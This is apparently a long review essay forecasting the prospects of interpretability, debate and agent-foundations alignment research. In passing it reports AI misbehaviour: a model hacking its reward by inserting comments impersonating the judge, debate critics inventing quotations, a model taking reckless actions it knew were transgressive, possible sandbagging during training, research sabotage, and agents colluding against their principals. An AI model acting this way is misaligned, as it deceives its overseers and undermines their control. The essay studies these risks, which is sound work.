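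Nobody can check these figures directly because no one knows what the model actually suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool indirectly by rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic. Measured suspicion fell, as it should if the tool works. But Anthropic also tried a probe for the same suspicion and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the prose descriptions, so at least one of the two methods must measure suspicion poorly.

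Anthropic also used steering to suppress the suspicion in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misbehavior rose moderately, mostly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often, but it stayed below the rate for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Steering along random directions had smaller effects, so the increase was probably not just a side effect of interfering with the model.

Later system cards continued the practice. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that its activations indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. Interpretability researchers have found things that they would have missed by reading only a model's output. There is much less evidence that complicated tools such as SAEs find more than simple probes and steering, which also use activations.

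### The 2027 target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei announced that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, so he could still win that bet if Anthropic missed the 2027 goal.

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, disagreed with Amodei in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda had once held a similar view but now saw interpretability as one safeguard among several, none of them highly reliable.

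As of December 2026, nothing published shows that Anthropic has met the target. To show that interpretability detects "most" problems, Anthropic would need to know how many it missed, and the audits report only what it found. If an audit finds eight problems, the model might have ten or a hundred. Researchers can calculate a detection rate for problems they plant themselves, but those may be easier to find than problems that arise by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from misalignment as low rather than very low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for the next version. Neither of these overall risk judgments includes a detection rate.

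"Reliably" is a demanding standard too, because false alarms can outnumber real ones when problems are rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.26% of ordinary turns, which would be the rate if all seven flagged coding turns were mistakes. If a model schemes in one turn out of 10,000 and the detector always catches it, every 10,000 turns will produce about one true alarm and 26 false ones, so about 4% of the alarms will be real. A developer could still use such a detector to decide which transcripts to read, but not to certify that a model is safe.

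### How the two aims score

The scores below are judgments.

| Signal | Ambitious aim | Modest aim |
|---|---|---|
| Advance predictions | Mixed: features exist and steering often works, but SAEs have not produced a complete set of concepts | Mixed: SAEs failed on unfamiliar data; measured suspicion fell in realistic tests, as predicted |
| Goals narrowed after failure | Poor: DeepMind dropped full reverse engineering | Fair: the aim is narrow already, and its users have not retreated from it |
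| Tests against simpler methods | Poor: every technique scores zero on the strictest tests | Mixed: simple probes beat SAEs; the newer prose tool beat baselines on a planted problem |
| Spread beyond the founders | Good, but much of the growth may belong to the modest aim | Good: several companies and academic groups use the tools |
| Founders and funders | Mixed: DeepMind left for technical reasons; Gao and others continue | Good: DeepMind moved toward it, and Anthropic uses it before releases |

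The evidence that interpretability research is spreading is the easiest to overrate. Khanbayov and Kurban's count of conference papers shows rapid growth, but nobody has separated the papers by the two aims or checked how many authors had ties to the founders. A better sign is that a researcher named Chalnev arrived at nearly the same prose tool independently of Anthropic. Publications from policy groups, such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, show that these groups take the work seriously but not that it succeeds.

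DeepMind's departure also appears in two rows, and both partly reflect the poor results in a third, so a forecaster should count the three as roughly one piece of bad news. The departure is some evidence against the agenda because the team published technical reasons for it and had invested heavily in SAEs. But Chris Olah, not this team, founded the agenda, and he helped start Anthropic, where work on circuits has continued.

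The most likely fate of the ambitious aim appears to be absorption. People who have no plans to explain a whole network are already adopting its tools, and *The Story So Far* (2026) describes a field that is exciting again after giving up on finding one technique that does everything. Refutation is unlikely, since the negative results apply to SAEs rather than to every way of understanding a network. Minsky and Papert's theorems had a similarly limited scope, and neural networks recovered. The ambitious aim could also go dormant and revive, perhaps once AI systems can do most of the tedious analysis.

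The signs suggest that the modest aim will be confirmed, at least for some tasks. Developers already use these tools to audit models before release, much as their inventors proposed. But the tools that succeed may not be very mechanistic. A linear probe can detect harmful intent without explaining how the model represents it, and the prose tool is itself a language model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their success would be weak evidence for Olah's claim that networks consist of readable circuits.

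The forecast for the ambitious aim should rise sharply if, within the next two years, researchers explain nearly all the behavior of a model the size of GPT-1 and the explanation passes the strict tests that every technique now fails. Success on an existing model would raise the forecast more than success on a model built to be interpretable.

A blind audit run by outsiders would be the most informative test of the modest aim. Some auditors would have access to the activations, others only to the model's outputs, and both groups would get the same time and budget. If the outputs-only group found just as many problems, much of the case for the modest aim would disappear. If the group with activations found clearly more, including problems nobody had planted, the case would become much stronger.

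## Debate research and the signs of its likely fate

Debate's proponents want to get honest answers from a powerful AI system by training a second system to expose the first one's mistakes to a judge. This doesn't require anyone to understand a model's internal computations. The agenda began in 2018 with a theorem and a toy experiment. Researchers have since found a serious flaw in the original game and designed a new one to avoid it. In a 2026 training run, debate finally beat a standard method, but only by a little.

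### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, the kind of training that produced superhuman Go programs, would find that strategy.

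Go also shows why a weak judge might be enough. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch a strong opponent attack it, follow the game to the end and count the score.

In theory, each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. Write H = 1 if the judge sides with the first debater. With an answer x and one reply y to question q, the first debater can win if

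there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

The answer has to hold up against every possible objection. Each further turn adds another quantifier, either "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the game can decide every problem in PSPACE.

Language models in 2018 could not hold a real debate, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that had learned to recognize digits from six pixels. The debaters saw the whole picture. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in all. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. The liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it, and without this rule accuracy fell to 74.4%.

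This was a favorable case because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues also listed reasons debate might fail with people. The first was that a judge who already believes something false may keep believing it, whatever the honest debater says.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the game with human debaters, who argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. The dishonest debaters found ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one. For example, they proposed letting an AI debater's opponent question a saved copy of that debater, to keep the debater from changing the meaning of its earlier statements.

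In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they could not stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can find the error.

A simplified version of their example uses a number N that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the numbers up to the square root of N into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The honest debater knows this but has to guess which one. After three rounds of splitting, the chance of having guessed right every time is 1 in 1,000, so the judge sees a debater who insists there is a mistake but can't point to it.

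The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming perfect players, who always know which part of a false claim is wrong, but real debaters have limited computing power.

In the example, the honest debater could reply that factors are known to be hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano accept this, but they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments had no obvious feature that identified them as obfuscated. Honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any step could make them fail.

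The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is therefore false in some important cases. Debate might still let people check arguments too long for them to check alone, but probably only if those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. In June 2026, Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the problem still had no good solution.

### Early experiments with human and AI judges

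Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage and the judge could not, which made the debaters better informed without making them smarter. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Longer debates had better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared human debates with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges were more accurate after debates. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if the truth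 has an advantage in debate.

But the debaters in these experiments could quote a passage that the judge could not see, much as the first debaters could reveal real pixels. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge was a weaker model but had the same information as the debaters. On these problems, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

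Two later results help explain when debate works. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often, which is mildly encouraging given the worry that capable debaters could deceive judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of code and logic problems, found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that rebuttals added almost nothing. Irving also says that debates between current models lose accuracy after a few turns. The long debates that the theory depends on remain largely untested.

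### Prover-estimator debate

One response to obfuscation is to make debaters write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater with realistic computing power can then win. This requirement is a serious drawback, because debate was supposed to spare people from needing the whole argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a different game, first proposed in 2025:

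1. The prover splits a claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

If the prover says that the last probability is too low, its reward for that round is

reward = truth − probability

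where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If it says "too high", the sign is reversed. The estimator gets the opposite reward. Earlier rounds use a similar rule to reward the prover for finding inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose a person could judge the ten ranges from the earlier example directly. The estimator knows that one claim is false but not which one, so it gives each claim a probability of 90%. The prover doesn't know either, so it picks a claim at random and says the probability is too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

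0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The trick no longer pays, because the estimator can express doubt without having to locate the error.

However, an estimator can also cast doubt on an honest argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. The game therefore works only for "stable" arguments, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ.

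Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A 1% doubt about each study then creates at most a 4% doubt about the majority. For a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each step has a 1% chance of error, but the proof is certainly wrong.

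The main theorem shows that an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim can earn a positive average reward against any estimator. It also shows that an honest estimator without much more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover from gaining much. The game rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is safe but unhelpful.

The guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, it is only 1/4,096, and a signal that weak might be hard to detect in training.

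Three researchers who became co-authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the theorem. Hilbert's program also needed frequent repairs, and they revealed little about whether it would succeed.

### What a safety case would need

A theorem about a game is only one part of an argument that a real system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest. Most of the work took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The sketch imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

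- training has taught the agent to play the debate game well;
- playing well means giving mostly correct answers;
- the error rate stays low after deployment, because debate training continues;
- a few errors cannot cause serious harm.

The last claim depends on where the agent works. In the sketch, it runs in an isolated data center that the developer resets after each job. In a made-up example where the agent takes 1,000 actions per job and 1% are harmful, it takes about ten harmful actions before each reset. The claim holds if successful sabotage would require many more than that.

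Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. A model might deliberately avoid trying some winning strategies so that training never reinforces them, and nobody can reliably rule this out. They have no evidence yet that the relevant arguments are stable, and they expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Even a complete version of the argument would cover only settings where a few mistakes could not be disastrous.

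### Whether training leads to honest play

Researchers can now test the first of the four claims experimentally. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports training small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as provers and estimators on QuALITY questions. Neither role learned much. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

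Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone does not explain it. But they list model size and computing power among their limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Because a small experiment can miss a real benefit, this one is weak evidence against prover-estimator debate.

A larger test at Google DeepMind gave better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged its answers and supplied the rewards. In the standard method, the judge saw only the answer. In the debate version, another copy of the model first wrote a critique for the judge, and this critic's reward rose when the judge rejected the answer.

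With the standard method, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the standard method, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training against the correct answers, which should set a rough upper limit, gave 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

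(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues also predicted that a weaker judge would benefit more from extra turns. When they prevented the judge from reasoning at length, a critique helped and a rebuttal helped further, as they had expected.

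However, the critics sometimes misled the judge. In early runs without a word limit, they won almost every time by writing long critiques that convinced the judge. A limit of up to 150 words kept the game balanced. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused their opponents of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which answers became more accurate while critics increasingly exploited the judge.

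This was a research experiment, and no developer is known to train its released models through debate. Irving said in June 2026 that the leading companies' plans all seemed to include some form of scalable oversight, which covers debate and other methods that help weak supervisors judge strong systems.

### Whether people can judge debates

A sufficiently persuasive AI system might talk a human judge into almost anything, so in a debate the judge also hears from an equally skilled opponent. Whether this helps depends on whether the truth has an advantage when both sides are persuasive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people, using unfamiliar scientific and technological developments such as "mirror life" as topics. About half of the judges began with a false belief about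 the topic, so the study addressed the first worry on the 2018 list. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The accuracy of panels that combined several judges' votes, weighted by confidence or another measure, rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These results suggest that people can correct a false belief after hearing both sides.

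The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the single-adviser group, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

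Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. These results matter because human judgment is expensive, and any large training run would probably rely on AI judges for most debates.

Biases that most judges share are a greater danger than random mistakes, because random mistakes tend to average out during training, while a debater can learn to exploit a shared bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases can cause systematic errors in human oversight. Their reanalysis also casts doubt on earlier work that seemed to show that a simple form of oversight helps.

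### How debate scores

The scores below are judgments.

| Signal | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advance predictions | Mixed | Some lies are too hard to refute, contrary to the central claim; extra turns helped a weak judge, as predicted |
| Goals narrowed after failure | Fair | The newest guarantees cover only stable arguments, but researchers still pursue the original aim |
| Tests against simpler methods | Mixed, improving | No consistent benefit when judges had the same information; a small, lasting benefit in mathematics training |
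| Spread beyond the founders | Fairly good | Several independent groups run experiments, but the founders' circle still produces most of the theory |
| Founders and funders | Fairly good | Irving still works on debate, as one bet among several |

The experimental work on debate has spread to more research groups than the theory has. Carro and several colleagues work in Buenos Aires, and Guan and Hou are at Harvard. Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research worked on both the confirmation bias study and *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). In contrast, Irving helped write the original proposal, both later theoretical protocols and the safety case. Independent interest in testing debate is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the tests succeed.

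Irving's recent career is little evidence against the agenda. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the UK AI Security Institute for family reasons. He then co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders describe their work as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". Debate is only one of those bets, so even a large donation to Resolution would be only weak evidence that funders believe in debate.

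Absorption seems to be the most likely fate of debate research. A critic that checks an answer once takes little compute, and the code and logic study suggests that it provides most of the benefit. Developers could adopt such critics without ever using long debates, much as they adopted step-by-step reasoning without the safety purpose of iterated amplification.

The same outcome only partly fits the definition of "confirmed" used here. It could be given that label because the 2018 paper treats an answer followed by one reply as a short debate, but the definition also requires that debate help with questions the judge could not have settled alone. The mathematics experiment partly meets that requirement. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems on its own, and the debate-trained model solved 74.7%. But the standard method reached 72.6%, so most of the improvement did not depend on debate. A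 research run also does not count as adoption.

The ambitious version, in which long debates let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves, has weaker prospects. Obfuscated arguments have not refuted it, because they defeat games in which the honest side must find the error, and prover-estimator debate works differently. This limited reach makes them more like Minsky and Papert's theorems than Gödel's. But debate rests on unusually precise mathematics, so a broader impossibility proof could refute it more decisively than anything could refute interpretability. Without such a proof, the ambitious version could become dormant if models remain bad at long debates, though it probably won't dissolve soon, given its current support.

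A more decisive experiment would use work that no program can grade, such as long research reports or large changes to software. Human judges would supervise the training, and experts would later spend days or weeks checking a sample of the results. The experiment should mainly compare full debate with a single critic on the same budget, and some debates should contain flaws that neither side can easily find. If full debate outperformed the single critic and its judges stayed accurate as the debaters became more capable, forecasters should sharply raise their estimate for the ambitious version. If stronger debaters made the judges less accurate, even a good record in mathematics would offer little reason to trust debate with harder questions.

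## Agent foundations research and the signs of its likely fate

Researchers in interpretability and debate work on the kinds of AI system that companies are building now. Agent foundations began before those systems existed, and its founders wanted a theory that would hold for any capable agent, however it was built. They and their successors have proved theorems, but almost none of the work has been tested on a working AI system, so several of the five signals are of little help here.

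### What the agenda set out to explain

The usual ideal of a rational agent considers every hypothesis about its surroundings, updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is an exact mathematical version of this ideal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where most of this agenda began, thought the ideal failed in situations a real AI system would face.

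One of these is uncertainty about mathematics. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. A real computer has to calculate the digit, and it needs a sensible way to guess until it finishes.

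A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. If two such agents try to predict each other, each has to model the other's model of itself, and so on without end.

Copies cause a different problem. Suppose two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player 0. In standard game theory, defecting is the rational choice because it earns one point more whatever the other player does. But identical copies in identical positions will make the same choice, so each can only earn 2 points by cooperating or 1 by defecting.

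The founders also wanted goals to stay stable when a system rewrites its own code or designs a successor. If the successor will act only on what it can prove, using the same rules of proof as the original, then the original has to believe that whatever those rules prove is true in order to trust it. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can prove. A system that proved this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the logics of knowledge and belief behind most formal models of agents, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

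None of these gaps prevents a company from building a useful product. The worry was about systems too capable for anyone to correct after a mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that practical systems will always rely on approximations, and that engineers will find it easier to make them reliable if they know the ideal being approximated.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's source code before they play. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This cooperation is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code ends it.

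Barasz and colleagues describe a better program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting to prove something about the other. Löb's theorem, which causes so much trouble for self-trust, gets them out:

1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that a proof of S exists.
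2. Each FairBot searches through all proofs, so each would find that its opponent cooperates, and would cooperate too.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the programs' code, and the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S itself.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. It holds even if different people write the two FairBots in different programming languages. As long as the rules of proof are sound, a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

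FairBot wastes points by cooperating with a program that cooperates with everyone. A variant called PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, so it defects against unconditional cooperators. This may seem ruthless, but Barasz and colleagues defend it by comparing such a cooperator to a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, yet people don't feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

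Barasz and colleagues say these theorems do not yet show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. No program of this type is best against all others, because if two of them ever behave differently, some third program will cooperate with one and defect against the other.

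Andrew Critch's 2016 version, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits the length of the proofs each program searches. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high it must be as an open problem. A larger difficulty is that language models' behavior depends on billions of learned weights, and nobody knows how to prove what a model will do in a negotiation. Success could also be unwelcome, since Levine warns that AI agents transparent to one another might collude against the people they work for.

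### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem prover publishes a few more results, and programs called traders buy and sell shares. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader with a fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

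This condition has many consequences. For example, suppose the market prices a conjecture at 30 cents and its negation at 50. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and since exactly one is true, the pair is worth $1. The trader gains 20 cents without knowing anything about the conjecture. If the market never corrected the mistake, the trader's profits would have no limit, so the two prices must eventually add up to $1.

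The digits of π work in a similar way. If the market kept pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 5 cents for larger and larger n, a trader who always bought would win one time in ten:

average profit = 0.1 × $1 − $0.05 = 5 cents a share

The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is some fast way to predict the digits.

The market can even handle statements about itself, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

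"Logical Induction" proves that an algorithm can meet the logical induction criterion, and that any reasoner meeting it will learn a wide range of logical patterns before it can prove them. The paper also states that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. The algorithm is extremely slow, and its beliefs can be badly wrong for a long time before they become good, with no computable bound on how long this takes.

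Logical induction also doesn't explain how to make decisions. The algorithm cannot focus its computation on an important question, and it has no guaranteed way to reason about the consequences of something impossible. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false, but once the theorem was proved, any conclusion followed logically from that assumption. An agent that runs a fixed program faces this problem whenever it compares its options, because the program will choose one of them and choosing any other is mathematically impossible.

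Garrabrant and colleagues hoped logical induction would lead to practical methods. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor is impossible to compute, but its idea of combining many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. Garrabrant's group suggested building a small version of their market for a limited subject and seeing whether it learned to follow logic. Ten years later, logical induction seems to be useful mainly in other theoretical work. Levine, for example, suggests using it to price the statement "my opponent will cooperate" while a program is still looking for a proof.

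### MIRI's retreat

MIRI recounts its history in its 2024 strategy update. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 they had dropped that assumption and turned to alignment. Agent foundations became the main focus in 2013, and more engineering-heavy projects replaced it from 2017 to 2020.

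MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that those later projects, the research he was most excited about, had "largely failed". They were mostly secret and aimed at new ways of building AI that would not depend on today's training methods. Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Agent foundations research had continued alongside them, and MIRI named two products of that work, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public research of the year.

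Donors still supported MIRI, which received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020 and expected to spend just over $7.4 million. As in biomedicine, funding was a poor guide to how well the research was going.

The retreat from agent foundations itself was slower. MIRI kept the team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of the month, because Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in time. Some members planned to continue as independent researchers. In August, Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reported that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and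 had not yet secured funding.

MIRI's leaders still hold the agenda's central claim that people understand far too little to build smarter-than-human AI safely, which is why they want governments to halt its development. Their departure is strong evidence that the theory will not be ready before very capable AI is built, but hardly any evidence that AI could be made safe without it. The agenda's prospects now depend partly on politics, since an international halt would give theorists more time.

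### Who carries the work on

The successors are few but active. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 10 outputs on agent foundations, 10 on natural abstractions, 6 on the wider agenda that includes infra-Bayesianism, and 4 on keeping goals stable through self-modification. These 30 outputs compare with 44 for sparse autoencoders and similar interpretability tools.

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions starts from the idea that different minds learning about the same world will settle on many of the same concepts. If this is right, people may be able to find their own concepts inside an AI system and refer to them when they give it goals. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent whose hypotheses may all be wrong, as they will be when the agent is much smaller than its world. Roughly, the agent keeps a set of probability estimates and chooses the action with the best worst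 case.

The clearest sign of outside interest is a Google paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). It develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies can rationally cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without reading each other's code.

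The agent's predictions can become accurate only if it starts with at least one hypothesis that correctly describes a world containing itself. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement with reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers and others introduced in 2015. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device, and they avoid paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. No company could build one, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that today's AI agents are also built on models that predict both actions and observations, which gives the theory at least a loose connection to real systems.

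Other researchers have taken up individual results. In a survey, Levine invites mathematicians with no background in AI safety to work on them, and describes a project in which Duclaux and colleagues use a computer to check FairBot-style cooperation and write the proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes the FairBot argument in an appendix, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) appeared as recently as November.

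### The dispute over deep theory

Richard Ngo defended the agenda in a 2026 retrospective on the alignment field. In Ngo's view, science advances most when new concepts replace an old way of seeing a subject, and theories built from such concepts can hold far beyond the conditions that prompted them. Alignment researchers need theories of this kind because they want their work to hold for systems much more capable than any they can test. Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently looks for such theories. Ngo was fairly dismissive of the agenda for five years before joining it about two years ago, and acknowledges having a stake in the argument.

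The argument is a good reason to want a deep theory, but a weaker reason to expect this group to find one. Ngo's examples include Newton and Darwin, whose ideas succeeded, and Faust and Meehl showed that such examples are weak evidence about the odds of success. Ngo also concedes that nobody has yet built on the FairBot result in a way that makes its depth obvious.

Slepnev, who found that result, replied that the field has little connection with the alignment of the AI now being built. Slepnev calls it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy, dislikes overselling it, and leaves others to decide whether it deserves funding. This view carries some weight because Slepnev has every reason to think highly of the work. There is also a good technical case that the connection is weak. Barasz and colleagues could write FairBot's decision rule in one line, whereas a language model's decision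 rules are produced by training. A theorem about programs like FairBot applies to a trained model only if someone can show that the model behaves enough like such a program.

Another critic doubted that intelligence has a simple theory. If it is a complicated collection of abilities, the critic argued, any elegant theory will rest on unrealistic assumptions, and studying human intelligence closely might be more useful. Ngo answered that motion looked just as messy before Newton, and life before Darwin. It is hard to tell whether a subject seems messy because it is messy or because nobody understands it yet. But this applies equally to every subject that never got a simple theory, so it does little to raise the odds that intelligence will get one.

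A better reason not to give up is that the effort has been small. A reply to MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Shared assumptions can delay progress, as when physicists who wrongly believed in absolute rest spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein's breakthrough. Ngo partly blames funders for the agenda's small size, noting that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. But by then MIRI's leaders were putting most of their effort into other projects, so a larger grant might not have funded much more theoretical work.

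MIRI may also have started too early. One participant in the discussion observed that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, and that many sciences had to wait for engineers to build something worth studying. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat, so theory and engineering probably helped each other. Either way, MIRI had no general-purpose AI agents to study in 2013, whereas a theorist can now compare a definition of agency with thousands of working examples.

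### How agent foundations scores

None of the scores in this table is a measurement.

| Signal | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advance predictions | Very little evidence | The main theorems predict nothing about trained models; natural abstractions could |
| Goals narrowed after failure | Mixed | Many successors study separate pieces, but Kosoy still wants a full theory |
| Tests against simpler methods | None | No developer is known to have tried the theory on a real safety task |
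| Spread beyond the founders | Fair, improving | Google researchers and some mathematicians use the results |
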